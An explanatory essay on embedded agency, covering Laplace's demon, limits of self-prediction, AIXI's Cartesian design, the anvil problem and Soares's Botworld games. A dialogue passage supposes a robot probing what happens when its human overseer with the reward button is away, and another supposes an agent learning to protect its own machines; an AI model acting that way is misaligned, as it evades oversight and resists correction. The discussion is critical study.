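# Embedded Agents and the Limits of Simulating the Universe from Inside It

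## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the universe it models?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on and reasons about. People and robots are embedded agents, and so are computer programs, since a program must run on a physical machine. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where many standard theories instead describe an agent that stands outside the world, receives observations from it and sends actions back.

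Suppose an agent wants to predict what will happen by running a perfect simulation of the universe. The simulation has to include the agent, the computer running the simulation, and the simulation itself. Some parts of that task may be impossible, while others may just take a lot of time or computing power. The oldest well-known version of the idea of perfect prediction doesn't include a computer.

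### Laplace's intellect

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation, 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. One formula would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and the intelligence would be uncertain of nothing, past or future. Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon.

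Laplace used the intelligence to explain why people need probability. He held that every event follows from earlier ones by law, so chance is only a name for human ignorance. He thought the path of a single molecule of air was as fixed as the orbit of a planet. His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and he predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace considered Clairaut's prediction confirmed by observation. He thought people could extend the method to other things but would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence.

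The comet is an easy case in one respect. Clairaut's papers had no noticeable gravitational pull on it, and it did not respond to his forecast, so he could leave himself out of his equations. For practical purposes, he was outside the system he was studying. Laplace put the intelligence he imagined in the same position. He did not say where it is, what it is made of or where it stores its data.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish external from embedded predictability. A universe is externally predictable if an observer outside it could predict all its future events from perfect knowledge of its initial conditions and laws. Embedded predictability means that a subsystem of the universe, such as a very powerful computer, could do the same. They accept that determinism implies external predictability but argue that it does not imply embedded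 predictability. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, suggests that Laplace probably had God in mind. He writes that in any world remotely like ours, no intelligence inside the world, even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict the world's actual future.

### A universe small enough to write down

A toy universe helps to fix the terms. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few allowed states, which a fixed rule updates step by step. The introductory example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* is a single row of cells, each either on or off. Take eight such cells and join the ends, so that the last cell is a neighbour of the first. Let the rule be that a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. If only the fourth cell is on at the start, the universe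 develops like this:

| Step | Row of cells (1 = on, 0 = off) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The state of a universe is its complete description at one time. Here that is a row of eight digits, and 256 such rows are possible. In classical physics it would be the position and momentum of every particle. A partial description is often not enough to predict what happens next. Predicting the fourth cell one step ahead requires knowing the third and fifth, and predicting it two steps ahead requires looking as far as the second and sixth. Hoefer makes the same point with starlight. A woman sees a bright star and decides to stay outdoors a little longer, but a month earlier the light she saw was still outside the solar system. If nothing travels faster than light, determining what she does a month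 in advance requires the state of a sphere one light-month in radius. Determining the entire future requires the state of all of space.

A deterministic law assigns exactly one later state to each present state. Rummens and Cuypers write this as U_t = f_L(U_0), where the law f_L takes the universe from its initial state U_0 to its state U_t at a later time t. The toy rule is deterministic, but a rule that switched cells on at random would not be. A deterministic law need not fix the past. The empty row at step 4 came from a striped row, but an empty row would also have produced it, so the earlier row cannot be worked out from step 4 alone. Laplace's intelligence could know the past as easily as the future, and Hoefer notes that a wide class of physical theories, if deterministic, are deterministic in both directions. Philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether the actual universe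 is deterministic. Arguments about prediction from the inside usually start from the assumption that it is, because determinism is the case most favourable to the predictor.

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. A program for the toy universe might compare each cell's two neighbours, write 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, then repeat the process on the new row. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, which no physical computer has. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. The same machine could compute the rows above or, with a different program, do long division.

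An exact simulation computes the complete state of a system at a chosen time, without approximation. Running the program above for three rounds gives the exact striped row at step 3. The forecast "half of the cells will be on at step 3" is also correct, but 70 different rows fit it, so this summary is not an exact simulation.

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. In a very large cellular automaton, an agent would be a block of cells whose changing pattern works as a computer, and the same rule would update its cells and all the others. In self-simulation, this block would compute a later state of the whole grid, including its own cells. Someone running the grid on a laptop doesn't have to simulate the laptop, because it isn't part of the grid.

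### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what is special about the block of cells. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller, so the game works as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what each series of presses would produce in any of them. He never has to think about himself, because he does not appear in the game.

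Emmy has no controller. She lives inside the environment she is trying to change, and her actions are part of it. This makes it hard to say what choosing is. Alexei can compare two buttons by working out what the game would do after each. Emmy will take only one action, and if she understands herself well enough, she may already know which one. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain it will not take the ten, it gives that action a probability of zero. It then has to divide zero by zero if it uses the usual formula for conditional probability to work out what would follow from taking the ten.

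In this comparison, an embedded agent has four characteristics. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to those of the environment.

The first mark sets Emmy apart from the agents in most AI theory. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that in classical reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from rewards, an agent is just an input and an output, with no physical world. The best-known ideal of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity. Emmy's inputs and outputs are less clearly defined. A large enough world might contain a second Emmy who runs the same code and has had the same experiences. Her decision would then occur in two places, and it is unclear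 whether she should count the other Emmy's action as her own output.

Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. She therefore cannot use ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a large collection of complete hypotheses and strikes out those that the evidence contradicts. *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of the same work by Demski and Garrabrant on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, notes, however, that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. In the toy universe, the rule and the first row fit into two lines of text, while each later row takes further work. Emmy may therefore be able to store a compact description of her world even though she cannot store its full state.

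The third and fourth marks are connected because Emmy is made of parts and can therefore rebuild her own machinery. She then needs some reason to trust that the changes will help and will leave her goals intact. Her parts can also work against one another. Alexei can ignore these problems because he can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four marks are entangled and do not divide the subject neatly. Size and common parts matter most for simulation, since an agent smaller than the universe is doubtful to have room for a model of it, and an agent made of the same parts as the universe has to model the machine that holds the model.

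Alexei is embedded too, since he is a person in a room. He is an outsider only with respect to the game, as Clairaut was with respect to the comet. An agent can be outside one system and inside another. The trouble starts when the system it wants to predict includes the agent itself.

### From self-prediction to "Embedded Agency"

The philosopher Karl Popper took up that case in 1950 with three arguments that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Two held, in essence, that a physical machine cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot contain enough information about itself. The other drew on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, which concern mathematical questions that a formal system cannot settle. Popper suggested that a computer could not foresee whether it would later be able to answer such a question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers find this unconvincing, since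 one could build a predictor that answers every such question with an error message, and that predictor could foresee the message.

During the 1960s and early 1970s, Donald MacKay, Michael Scriven, and P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans developed a different argument, about predictions that fail because the predicted system reacts to them. David Lewis, I. J. Good, Alvin Goldman and others replied. Much of this debate was about free will, and Scriven called his 1965 paper "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior". Rummens and Cuypers, who revived the argument after interest in it had faded, point out that a simple electronic device can take the human's place in it. Ismael (2019) returned to the argument in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, using the term "natural oracle" for a Laplacean intelligence inside the universe, meaning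 a subsystem that can predict all future events from knowledge of the past.

AI researchers reached the same questions by trying to design a machine that learns about the world it is in. Their best theories of learning had no place for the machine itself. The essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls this problem naturalized induction and says that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. Rob Bensinger continued the discussion in *Bridge Collapse* (2014), which treats reductionism as an engineering problem. In this discussion, theories that separate the agent from its environment came to be called "Cartesian", after René Descartes's division of mind from body. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Nate Soares's report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, in which an agent must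 use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", first published as a sequence of online posts in 2018, connected this problem to others about choice, trust and self-improvement.

Rummens and Cuypers assume a predictor with perfect data and unlimited memory and computing power, and ask whether its predictions can still fail. Demski and Garrabrant instead start from an agent that is too small to model its whole world, and ask how it should think.

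### Four difficulties

Behind the general claim that nothing can simulate the universe from inside it are four separate difficulties.

- Memory: an exact simulation has to hold the complete state of the universe, and that state includes the computer and everything in its memory. The difficulty is whether a part can store a full description of the whole to which it belongs.
- Time: the computer has to work through everything that happens between now and the chosen moment, its own operations included. The difficulty is whether it can finish before that moment arrives.
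- Feedback: a prediction is itself an event in the world and can change what it is about, as when a road crew sees a map of the unfinished road and builds a different route in order to prove the map wrong. The difficulty is whether any prediction would still be true once the people or machines it concerns had learned of it.
- Physical disturbance: a computer has mass, uses energy and gives off heat, so it pulls on the matter around it and warms it, whether or not anyone reads the output. The difficulty is whether the simulation can take full account of the hardware that runs it.

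The limits set by time and feedback are the easiest to confuse. In Scriven's version of the self-defeating prediction, the contrary system repeats the predictor's calculation without receiving the prediction, then does the opposite. This raises the question of which of the two calculates faster. Ismael shows that speed doesn't matter if the predictor has to reveal its answer, because the contrary system waits for the answer and acts against it. More memory doesn't help either, since Rummens and Cuypers allow their predictor as much as it needs and it still fails. A predictor that did not reveal its answer would avoid this problem, but it would still have to store the state of the universe and finish its calculation on time.

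Ismael also considers whether heat or energy requirements might prevent anyone from setting up the contest between predictor and contrary device. She judges such obstacles "too shallow" to resolve the puzzle, which arises from the order of causes and effects. We also can't use the puzzle to determine how much a computer's heat and weight would reduce the accuracy of a forecast that nobody reads.

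## How do Cartesian models separate the agent from the world, and where does that fail?

Cartesian models avoid the difficulties of self-simulation by keeping the agent outside its environment. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, has a one-line definition, so we can see exactly where it separates the agent from the environment and which mistakes follow.

### Two machines and two shared tapes

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the interaction between agent and environment as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from all past actions and percepts.

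Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its calculations, which the other machine can't read or write on. The environment can send the agent misleading percepts, but it can't damage the agent's memory or change its policy.

This arrangement removes all four difficulties of self-simulation. The agent's work tape has no size limit and isn't part of the environment, so the agent never has to store a description of its own memory. The environment doesn't change until the agent has written its action, so the agent could take a million years to choose without missing anything. A prediction on the work tape can't affect the environment before the agent acts on it, and the calculation gives off no heat. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded"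 in an unknown environment, meaning only that the tapes connect the two.

### The AIXI formula

If the agent knew which program the environment was running, it could in principle check every possible course of action over a finite lifetime and choose the best. Hutter calls this assumption unrealistic. AIXI instead considers every program that the environment might be running and gives more weight to shorter ones. At step k of a lifetime that ends at step m, it chooses the action

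a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here *a* stands for an action, *e* for a percept and *r* for the reward in that percept. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum contains the agent's beliefs. U is a universal Turing machine, and q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves a program's weight. A ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. Only programs that reproduce every percept so far count towards the sum, so AIXI learns by discarding programs that have made a false prediction.

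The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end of the agent's life. Each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might send, and each maximisation picks the action with the highest average. The sums and maximisations alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The "arg" at the front makes the formula return the best action rather than the reward AIXI expects from it.

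Suppose two programs fit the past, one ten bits long and the other twelve, and AIXI looks only one step ahead. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI in effect gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, while the longer one predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one. If it gets no reward, AIXI discards the shorter program and pulls the right lever next time.

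According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In a particular environment, another agent may do better.

Actions enter the formula only as inputs to q, so a program has to predict the percepts that follow an action but not the action itself. The formula also maximises at every later step, so AIXI plans as though it will always choose its actions by the same rule. AIXI can't learn otherwise from any percept, because this assumption is part of the formula rather than of the programs it tests.

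### Why AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses

To calculate the last sum exactly, we would have to know which programs print the right percepts. A program that has printed nothing for a year might print the right percept tomorrow, or never. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish, and the same obstacle arises here. We can run more programs for longer and add up the weights of those that succeed. This total approaches the true value from below, but we never know how far below it still is.

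Choosing an action is harder still. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the correct one, although nobody would know when it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI in its usual form isn't limit-computable. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, it is difficult to establish that they are tied and not just very close, even though the agent could take either. The other is that, for agents with an infinite lifetime, the usual definition of an action's value counts only histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable version by changing that definition and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

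AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can compute or at least approximate from below. AIXI itself falls outside this class, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and add that AIXI can't consider a world containing a second AIXI either, though they report that a recent extension to several embedded agents has addressed both problems.

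This matters because of realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI typically work well only if this assumption holds. They consider it a weak assumption for AIXI, which has an extremely large set of hypotheses. That seems fair if AIXI is outside the world, but if it is inside, the assumption is false no matter what else the world contains.

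An uncomputable agent could never exist in a computable universe, but a computable agent can also be missing from the list of programs it considers. Hutter defined a computable agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. He argues that it is superior to any other agent within the same limits. AIXItl can't be on its own list because it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100, that is about 10^30 times the limit.

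*The Problem with AIXI* discusses this gap in a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and Rob B, who presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments along with some of his own. Xia answers that a small program can still contain generalisations about larger ones, just as a person can think about a galaxy without a galaxy-sized brain. She is right that a useful self-model need not be exact. AIXItl can't have an exact self-model, and the rest of the debate is about whether it can acquire a useful one.

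### The anvil

Suppose a robot runs AIXItl on a computer in its chest and considers dropping an anvil on itself. It can predict that the blow will crush the casing and break the camera. But its formula still contains actions for the steps after the blow, and AIXItl chooses them as though the computer were undamaged. Rob B claims that AIXItl cannot represent the fact that its future choices depend on a breakable object.

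Xia suggests adding a sensor that scans the computer's transistors and reports each one's state. AIXItl would then learn how its memory works and how events in the room affect it. Rob B replies that it would only learn to predict the sensor's readings. Whatever the readings were, its formula would still generate its later actions from undamaged memories. He says that what AIXItl would expect after the blow depends on its past. An agent that had always been in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. One that had often had grit on its lens might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

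Xia then proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can consider that its percepts might end. Rob B objects that a program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that carries on, and an agent that has never seen its percepts stop has no evidence for the extra rule. Xia answers with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which a simple program might continue with 2 and then zeros forever. Rob B accepts the example but doubts that a robot's whole life would ever follow such a simple pattern.

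The mathematics allows for death more than the dialogue suggests. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that an interaction may end at a finite time, and the theory allows for this by letting the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. AIXI can therefore consider a world in which the percepts stop when the anvil lands. It is less clear whether AIXI would give this world much weight before trying the experiment. That depends on whether the shortest program that simulates the robot's surroundings and outputs its percepts would keep producing output after the computer was destroyed, and Rob B does not prove that it would.

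### Soares's two games

Nate Soares tested the Cartesian assumption using games with exact payoffs. The first takes place in Botworld, a cellular automaton in which robots store their programs in registers that other robots can inspect. AIXItl runs in the registers of a robot named Rob. It receives percepts through an input register and acts by writing commands to an output register.

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a second robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. At the end, the player scores the value of everything held by robots in the left cell. Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop his own cargo on the same step. Rob would then have just enough time to pick up the $100 cargo and carry it back to the left cell.

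Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it looks at Rob's first eight registers. It agrees to the trade only if they contain a short, specific program that will drop the cargo and do nothing else that turn. A simple fixed program can meet this demand and score $100, but AIXItl can't, because it controls only what it writes to the output register and Omega examines the registers that hold AIXItl itself. Soares lets the game repeat so that AIXItl can learn the rules, but this makes no difference. A larger AIXItl, or even a full AIXI, would do no better.

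In the second game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Finding out how to exploit Omega requires a long calculation.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

Omega can measure Rob's temperature, and it defects if Rob heats up. Rob does best by cooperating without doing the calculation, and receives 2. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every action and cannot skip this step, so Rob heats up no matter which action AIXItl chooses. Omega then defects, and Rob receives 1.

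In both games, the program affects the world in ways other than through its chosen outputs. The games refute the claim that AIXItl is the best possible program of its size for a robot to run, because Hutter's argument covers only effects that pass through the output channel. They don't show that AIXItl would be useless in Botworld, since an engineer could let it write whole programs for Rob, run each one and then restore AIXItl from a backup. Soares accepts that some variant might learn to win, but notes that we know much less about an agent that chooses its own source code. We couldn't be sure that its successor would still have a model of its environment.

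In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) finds the heat example unconvincing. He discusses a later version where an agent may take one prize from a box or try to crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a long calculation, and a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent becomes too hot. Wyeth argues that an agent that can choose its calculations will learn from experience which ones produce heat. An agent without that choice faces an unfair test, though it can still learn to predict that it will heat up.

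### Radiation and doubts about control

Wyeth suggests a better example, in which the heat causes hardware errors that make the agent do something it didn't intend. In a simpler version, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear accident, and the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI predicts its percepts but only plans its actions. It would keep returning to the dangerous rooms because it would always plan to behave properly on the next visit.

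This example avoids Wyeth's objection to the thermometer. The robot can have plenty of experience of the room and can choose whether to enter, but it still draws the wrong conclusion. Wyeth and Hutter devised a modified agent, "hardened AIXI", to deal with the problem. At every step, it recalculates what it actually chose in the past, so it can attribute any difference between its choice and what its body did to the environment.

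A Cartesian agent might also run into a problem as it learns more about its own hardware. *AIXI and Existential Despair* considers an AIXI-like agent in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. The agent compares two models of the world. In Model 1, its decisions set the signal on the output wire, and the laws of physics govern everything else. In Model 2, the laws of physics govern everything, including the computer in the box, and the agent's decisions have no separate influence.

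Both models predict the same percepts, but Model 1 needs extra instructions to specify where the decisions enter the world. The essay's estimate for these instructions is 10,000 bits, so Model 2 receives 2^10,000 times as much weight. If Model 2 is true, however, every action leads to the same reward, so the model can't help the agent choose. The agent's choice then depends on strange models of intermediate length. In one of them, the agent receives a large reward if it ever outputs a certain string of digits, so it might spend its time trying one string after another.

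One reader of the essay objected that for every model that predicts a reward for a string, there is an equally short model that predicts a penalty, so the two should cancel. Another correctly pointed out that AIXI's complexity penalty doesn't apply to actions the way it applies to percepts. But the 10,000 bits are needed to locate the output wire, and the actions themselves add no bits in either model.

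A more serious limitation is that Model 2 has to compute what the agent will do. No program can do this for the ideal AIXI, and for AIXItl the calculation takes longer than any program on its list is allowed to run. The argument therefore applies to approximations that can reason loosely about machines like themselves, and their behavior would depend on details the essay leaves open.

### Predicting actions together with percepts

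An obvious repair is to let the hypotheses predict the agent's actions too. Wyeth and Hutter examine such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. AIXI's programs take actions as input and print percepts, whereas joint AIXI's programs take no input and print the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. Shorter programs again have more weight. To compare two actions, joint AIXI adds each to the history so far and works out which percepts would probably come next.

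Joint AIXI can learn about the world from its own behaviour, because a program now gains weight by correctly predicting the agent's actions. If another robot is running the same code, the agent's choice is evidence about what that robot will do. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world.

The change also reintroduces the realizability problem. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its programs can carry out, so none is guaranteed to predict those actions well. As Wyeth puts it, "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it." Wyeth and Hutter can't assume anything useful about the actions, so they study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

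In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds. Ordinary AIXI can also predict the rewards, because one of its programs simply copies the action. That program is never wrong, so AIXI never assigns the true series of rewards a probability lower than the program's initial weight. In joint AIXI, a program's weight also depends on how well it has predicted the actions, so the copying program doesn't provide the same guarantee.

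Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero. They rely on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about infinite strings in which every second digit repeats the one before it. For some of these strings, the probability that a universal distribution gives to the repetition never settles near 1. Wyeth and Hutter treat the first digit of each pair as the action and the second as the reward.

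Small doubts compound over a long history. If an agent gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on each of fifty steps, it would give the whole series of rewards a probability of at most 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

The failure depends on the probability the distribution assigns to the history ending. If it gives 0.6 to the correct digit, 0.1 to the wrong one and 0.3 to no digit following, normalisation removes the 0.3 and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of the correct digit to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation at every step, the agent's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, as long as the interaction never ends. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

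Neither theorem shows that joint AIXI itself fails. The harmful sequences of actions are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one of them. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Before their paper, researchers had usually assumed without proof that this approach fails. The paper shows that AIXI's guarantee of learning doesn't automatically hold when the agent also predicts its own actions. More elaborate models, such as reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, are meant to restore that guarantee.

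### What a Cartesian agent can learn about itself

Defenders of AIXI mostly accept that it has no exact model of itself, but they doubt that this would matter much in practice. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter gave a rough summary of his view. In this view, an agent with a camera can watch itself act, just as a person can see their own hand while writing. It will find regularities in what it sees and gradually work out how its body and machinery behave, except possibly for whatever generates its actions and keeps them in memory.

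Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines in different cities, which share their data. If someone destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It can learn that losing machines lowers its rewards, which would give it a reason to protect the others. An agent running on a single computer could not learn this way, because an anvil dropped on that computer would destroy the agent.

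Xia responds that a supervisor could train the agent with smaller dangers, reducing the reward whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff, since AIXI is extremely good at extending a pattern to new cases. Rob B has three objections. The robot would learn what its supervisors consider deadly, which may not include unfamiliar threats. It might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff and accept a small penalty to find out. Finally, it would notice that the penalties come from a person with a button and might test what happens when that person is away.

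Both sides take their main evidence from human beings. People were intelligent long before anyone knew how the brain worked, and one commenter says his children would have been maimed or killed by mistakes of this sort if their parents hadn't watched over them. Another points out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife, which is close to AIXI's expectation that its percepts will continue. Such people still generally avoid falling anvils, so an agent can behave prudently without an accurate theory of its own death.

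Rob B replies that people can learn from what happens to others. When they see someone die or suffer brain damage, they conclude that the same could happen to them, because they regard themselves as one mind among many. He argues that AIXI can't infer this, since it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as the agents it observes.

A commenter suggests putting several AIXItls in a room with mirrors and letting each read the others' inputs. If an anvil fell on one, the others would see its inputs turn to garbage and might learn to avoid anvils. Another reader objects that the survivors' own inputs would continue, and that a complete model of one AIXItl wouldn't fit into another. Even so, the survivors could still draw a rough analogy between machines that look and behave alike, though nobody in the discussion proves whether AIXItl would.

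The separation can also be useful. One commenter argues that it helps an agent to assume that it can choose its actions freely, whatever theory it is testing. But some experiments on one's own memory are impossible, because intending to carry them out changes the memory. For a chess program whose opponent sees only the moves, treating the program as separate from the world loses no accuracy. The approximation becomes less accurate when other agents can inspect the program, when its heat affects the outcome, or when the environment can alter its memory.

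The critics have shown that AIXI's formula contains an assumption that is false for any physical agent, and that this assumption lowers its score in some games, but not that a carefully trained approximation would destroy itself. AIXI's defenders have given good reasons to think that such an agent could learn a lot about its body, but they haven't proved that it would learn enough before making a fatal mistake. Rob B proposes an alternative agent that looks for simple universes likely to contain it, together with "bridge hypotheses" that link its internal states to physical events. Xia objects that Rob B hasn't shown mathematically that this would work any better, and Rob B agrees.

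A rough self-model might be enough for everyday prudence, but self-simulation requires an exact one. The exception in Hutter's reported defence then matters, because the part of the machine that produces and stores the agent's actions would also run the simulation. A camera that shows the agent its own hand doesn't give it an exact record of what that part is doing.

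## Can the universe be written as a computer program at all?

A short program can produce every row of the toy universe from its rule and its first row. If the real universe has no such program, no computer inside or outside it could simulate it exactly.

Physicists broadly assume that the universe can be written as a computer program. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) describes this assumption, called the physical Church-Turing thesis, as the claim that a Turing machine with enough information about the present could calculate in advance the future value of anything we can measure. He notes that the thesis's precise wording is much debated, but that nobody has proposed an experiment with a fully specified starting point whose result would be impossible, even in theory, to compute beforehand.

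The physical Church–Turing thesis is named after a 1936 conjecture by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing that Turing's universal machine can compute every function people would naturally regard as computable. The conjecture could be true and the physical thesis false if some natural process did something no step-by-step calculation could match.

### Three claims in one

Saying that the universe is a program combines three claims. The first is that the laws are computable, so a program could work out later states from earlier ones. The second is that the present state, which the program needs as input, fits into finite data. The third is that there is enough time, memory and energy to run the program.

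A universe can satisfy some of these claims and not others. Suppose a world's entire state is one number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step the number doubles and loses whatever stands before the point, which simply deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…. But to know which half of the range the number will be in after fifty steps, we need the fifty-first digit of the starting number, and to know its whole future we need every digit. A program can generate the endless digits of some numbers, such as 1/3. But there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and far more real numbers than that, so almost all real numbers have no program. This world has a computable law, but its state usually can't be written as finite data.

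Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, describes the opposite case, a device that would accept any whole number, which stands for a program, and signal within a fixed time whether that program will ever finish. The input is finite, but no Turing machine could do the same job. Deutsch sees nothing paradoxical in a physical theory that predicts such a device. An ordinary computer could refute the theory by finishing a program that the device had marked as endless. He concludes that the physical thesis is an empirical claim, which logic alone can't settle.

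### Endless digits and exact simulation

In a 1981 keynote lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman asked whether a computer could "do exactly the same as nature". In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) answered that exact simulation is possible only if a finite number of logical operations can account for everything that happens in a finite volume of space and time. The physics he knew doesn't meet this condition, because it allows arbitrarily small distances and sums infinitely many terms. If exact simulation is possible, he said, then "physical law is wrong".

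He suggested replacing continuous space with a lattice of separate points and letting time jump forward in tiny steps. On a simple lattice, light would travel at slightly different speeds in different directions. Experimenters could test the proposal by looking for this difference.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder later raised a related objection to the idea that we live in a simulation, arguing that a lattice of bits wouldn't reproduce the symmetries of special relativity. Scott Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, replied that the bits don't have to be points in space, since space itself might emerge from them. He relied on the Bekenstein bound, a limit on the information in a bounded region that physicists derived by thinking about black holes. If the bound holds and space keeps expanding as expected, about 10^122 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits,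 would describe the whole observable universe. Hossenfelder answered in the comments that she didn't consider such a simulation impossible, but that nobody yet knows how to do it.

Describing a finite number of qubits exactly can still take endless digits. The state of three qubits, for example, consists of eight numbers called amplitudes, which determine the probabilities of measurement results, and each can have endless digits. Aaronson therefore claims only that an ordinary computer could simulate the observable universe "to high precision", in roughly 2^(10^122) steps.

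One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the thesis would be almost trivial if the universe had a strictly finite number of states. The toy universe has 256 possible rows, so a table with 256 entries can represent any deterministic law for it. For a finite deterministic universe, a more informative question is whether the law is short enough to write down and use.

### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch restated the thesis as a physical principle that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every system that is open to experiment. "Finite means" here means that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that we can state in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment could statistically distinguish its outputs from those of the real system when both start from equivalent inputs. This differs from an exact simulation, which must produce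 the actual later state.

A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate every classical system. A classical system has a continuous range of possible states, while the finite inputs to a Turing machine can be put in a list, so most states have no input that represents them. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real, finite system that loses energy to its surroundings. For ideal closed systems, he claimed only arbitrarily high accuracy. The universe as a whole has no surroundings, so the weaker claim seems to apply to it.

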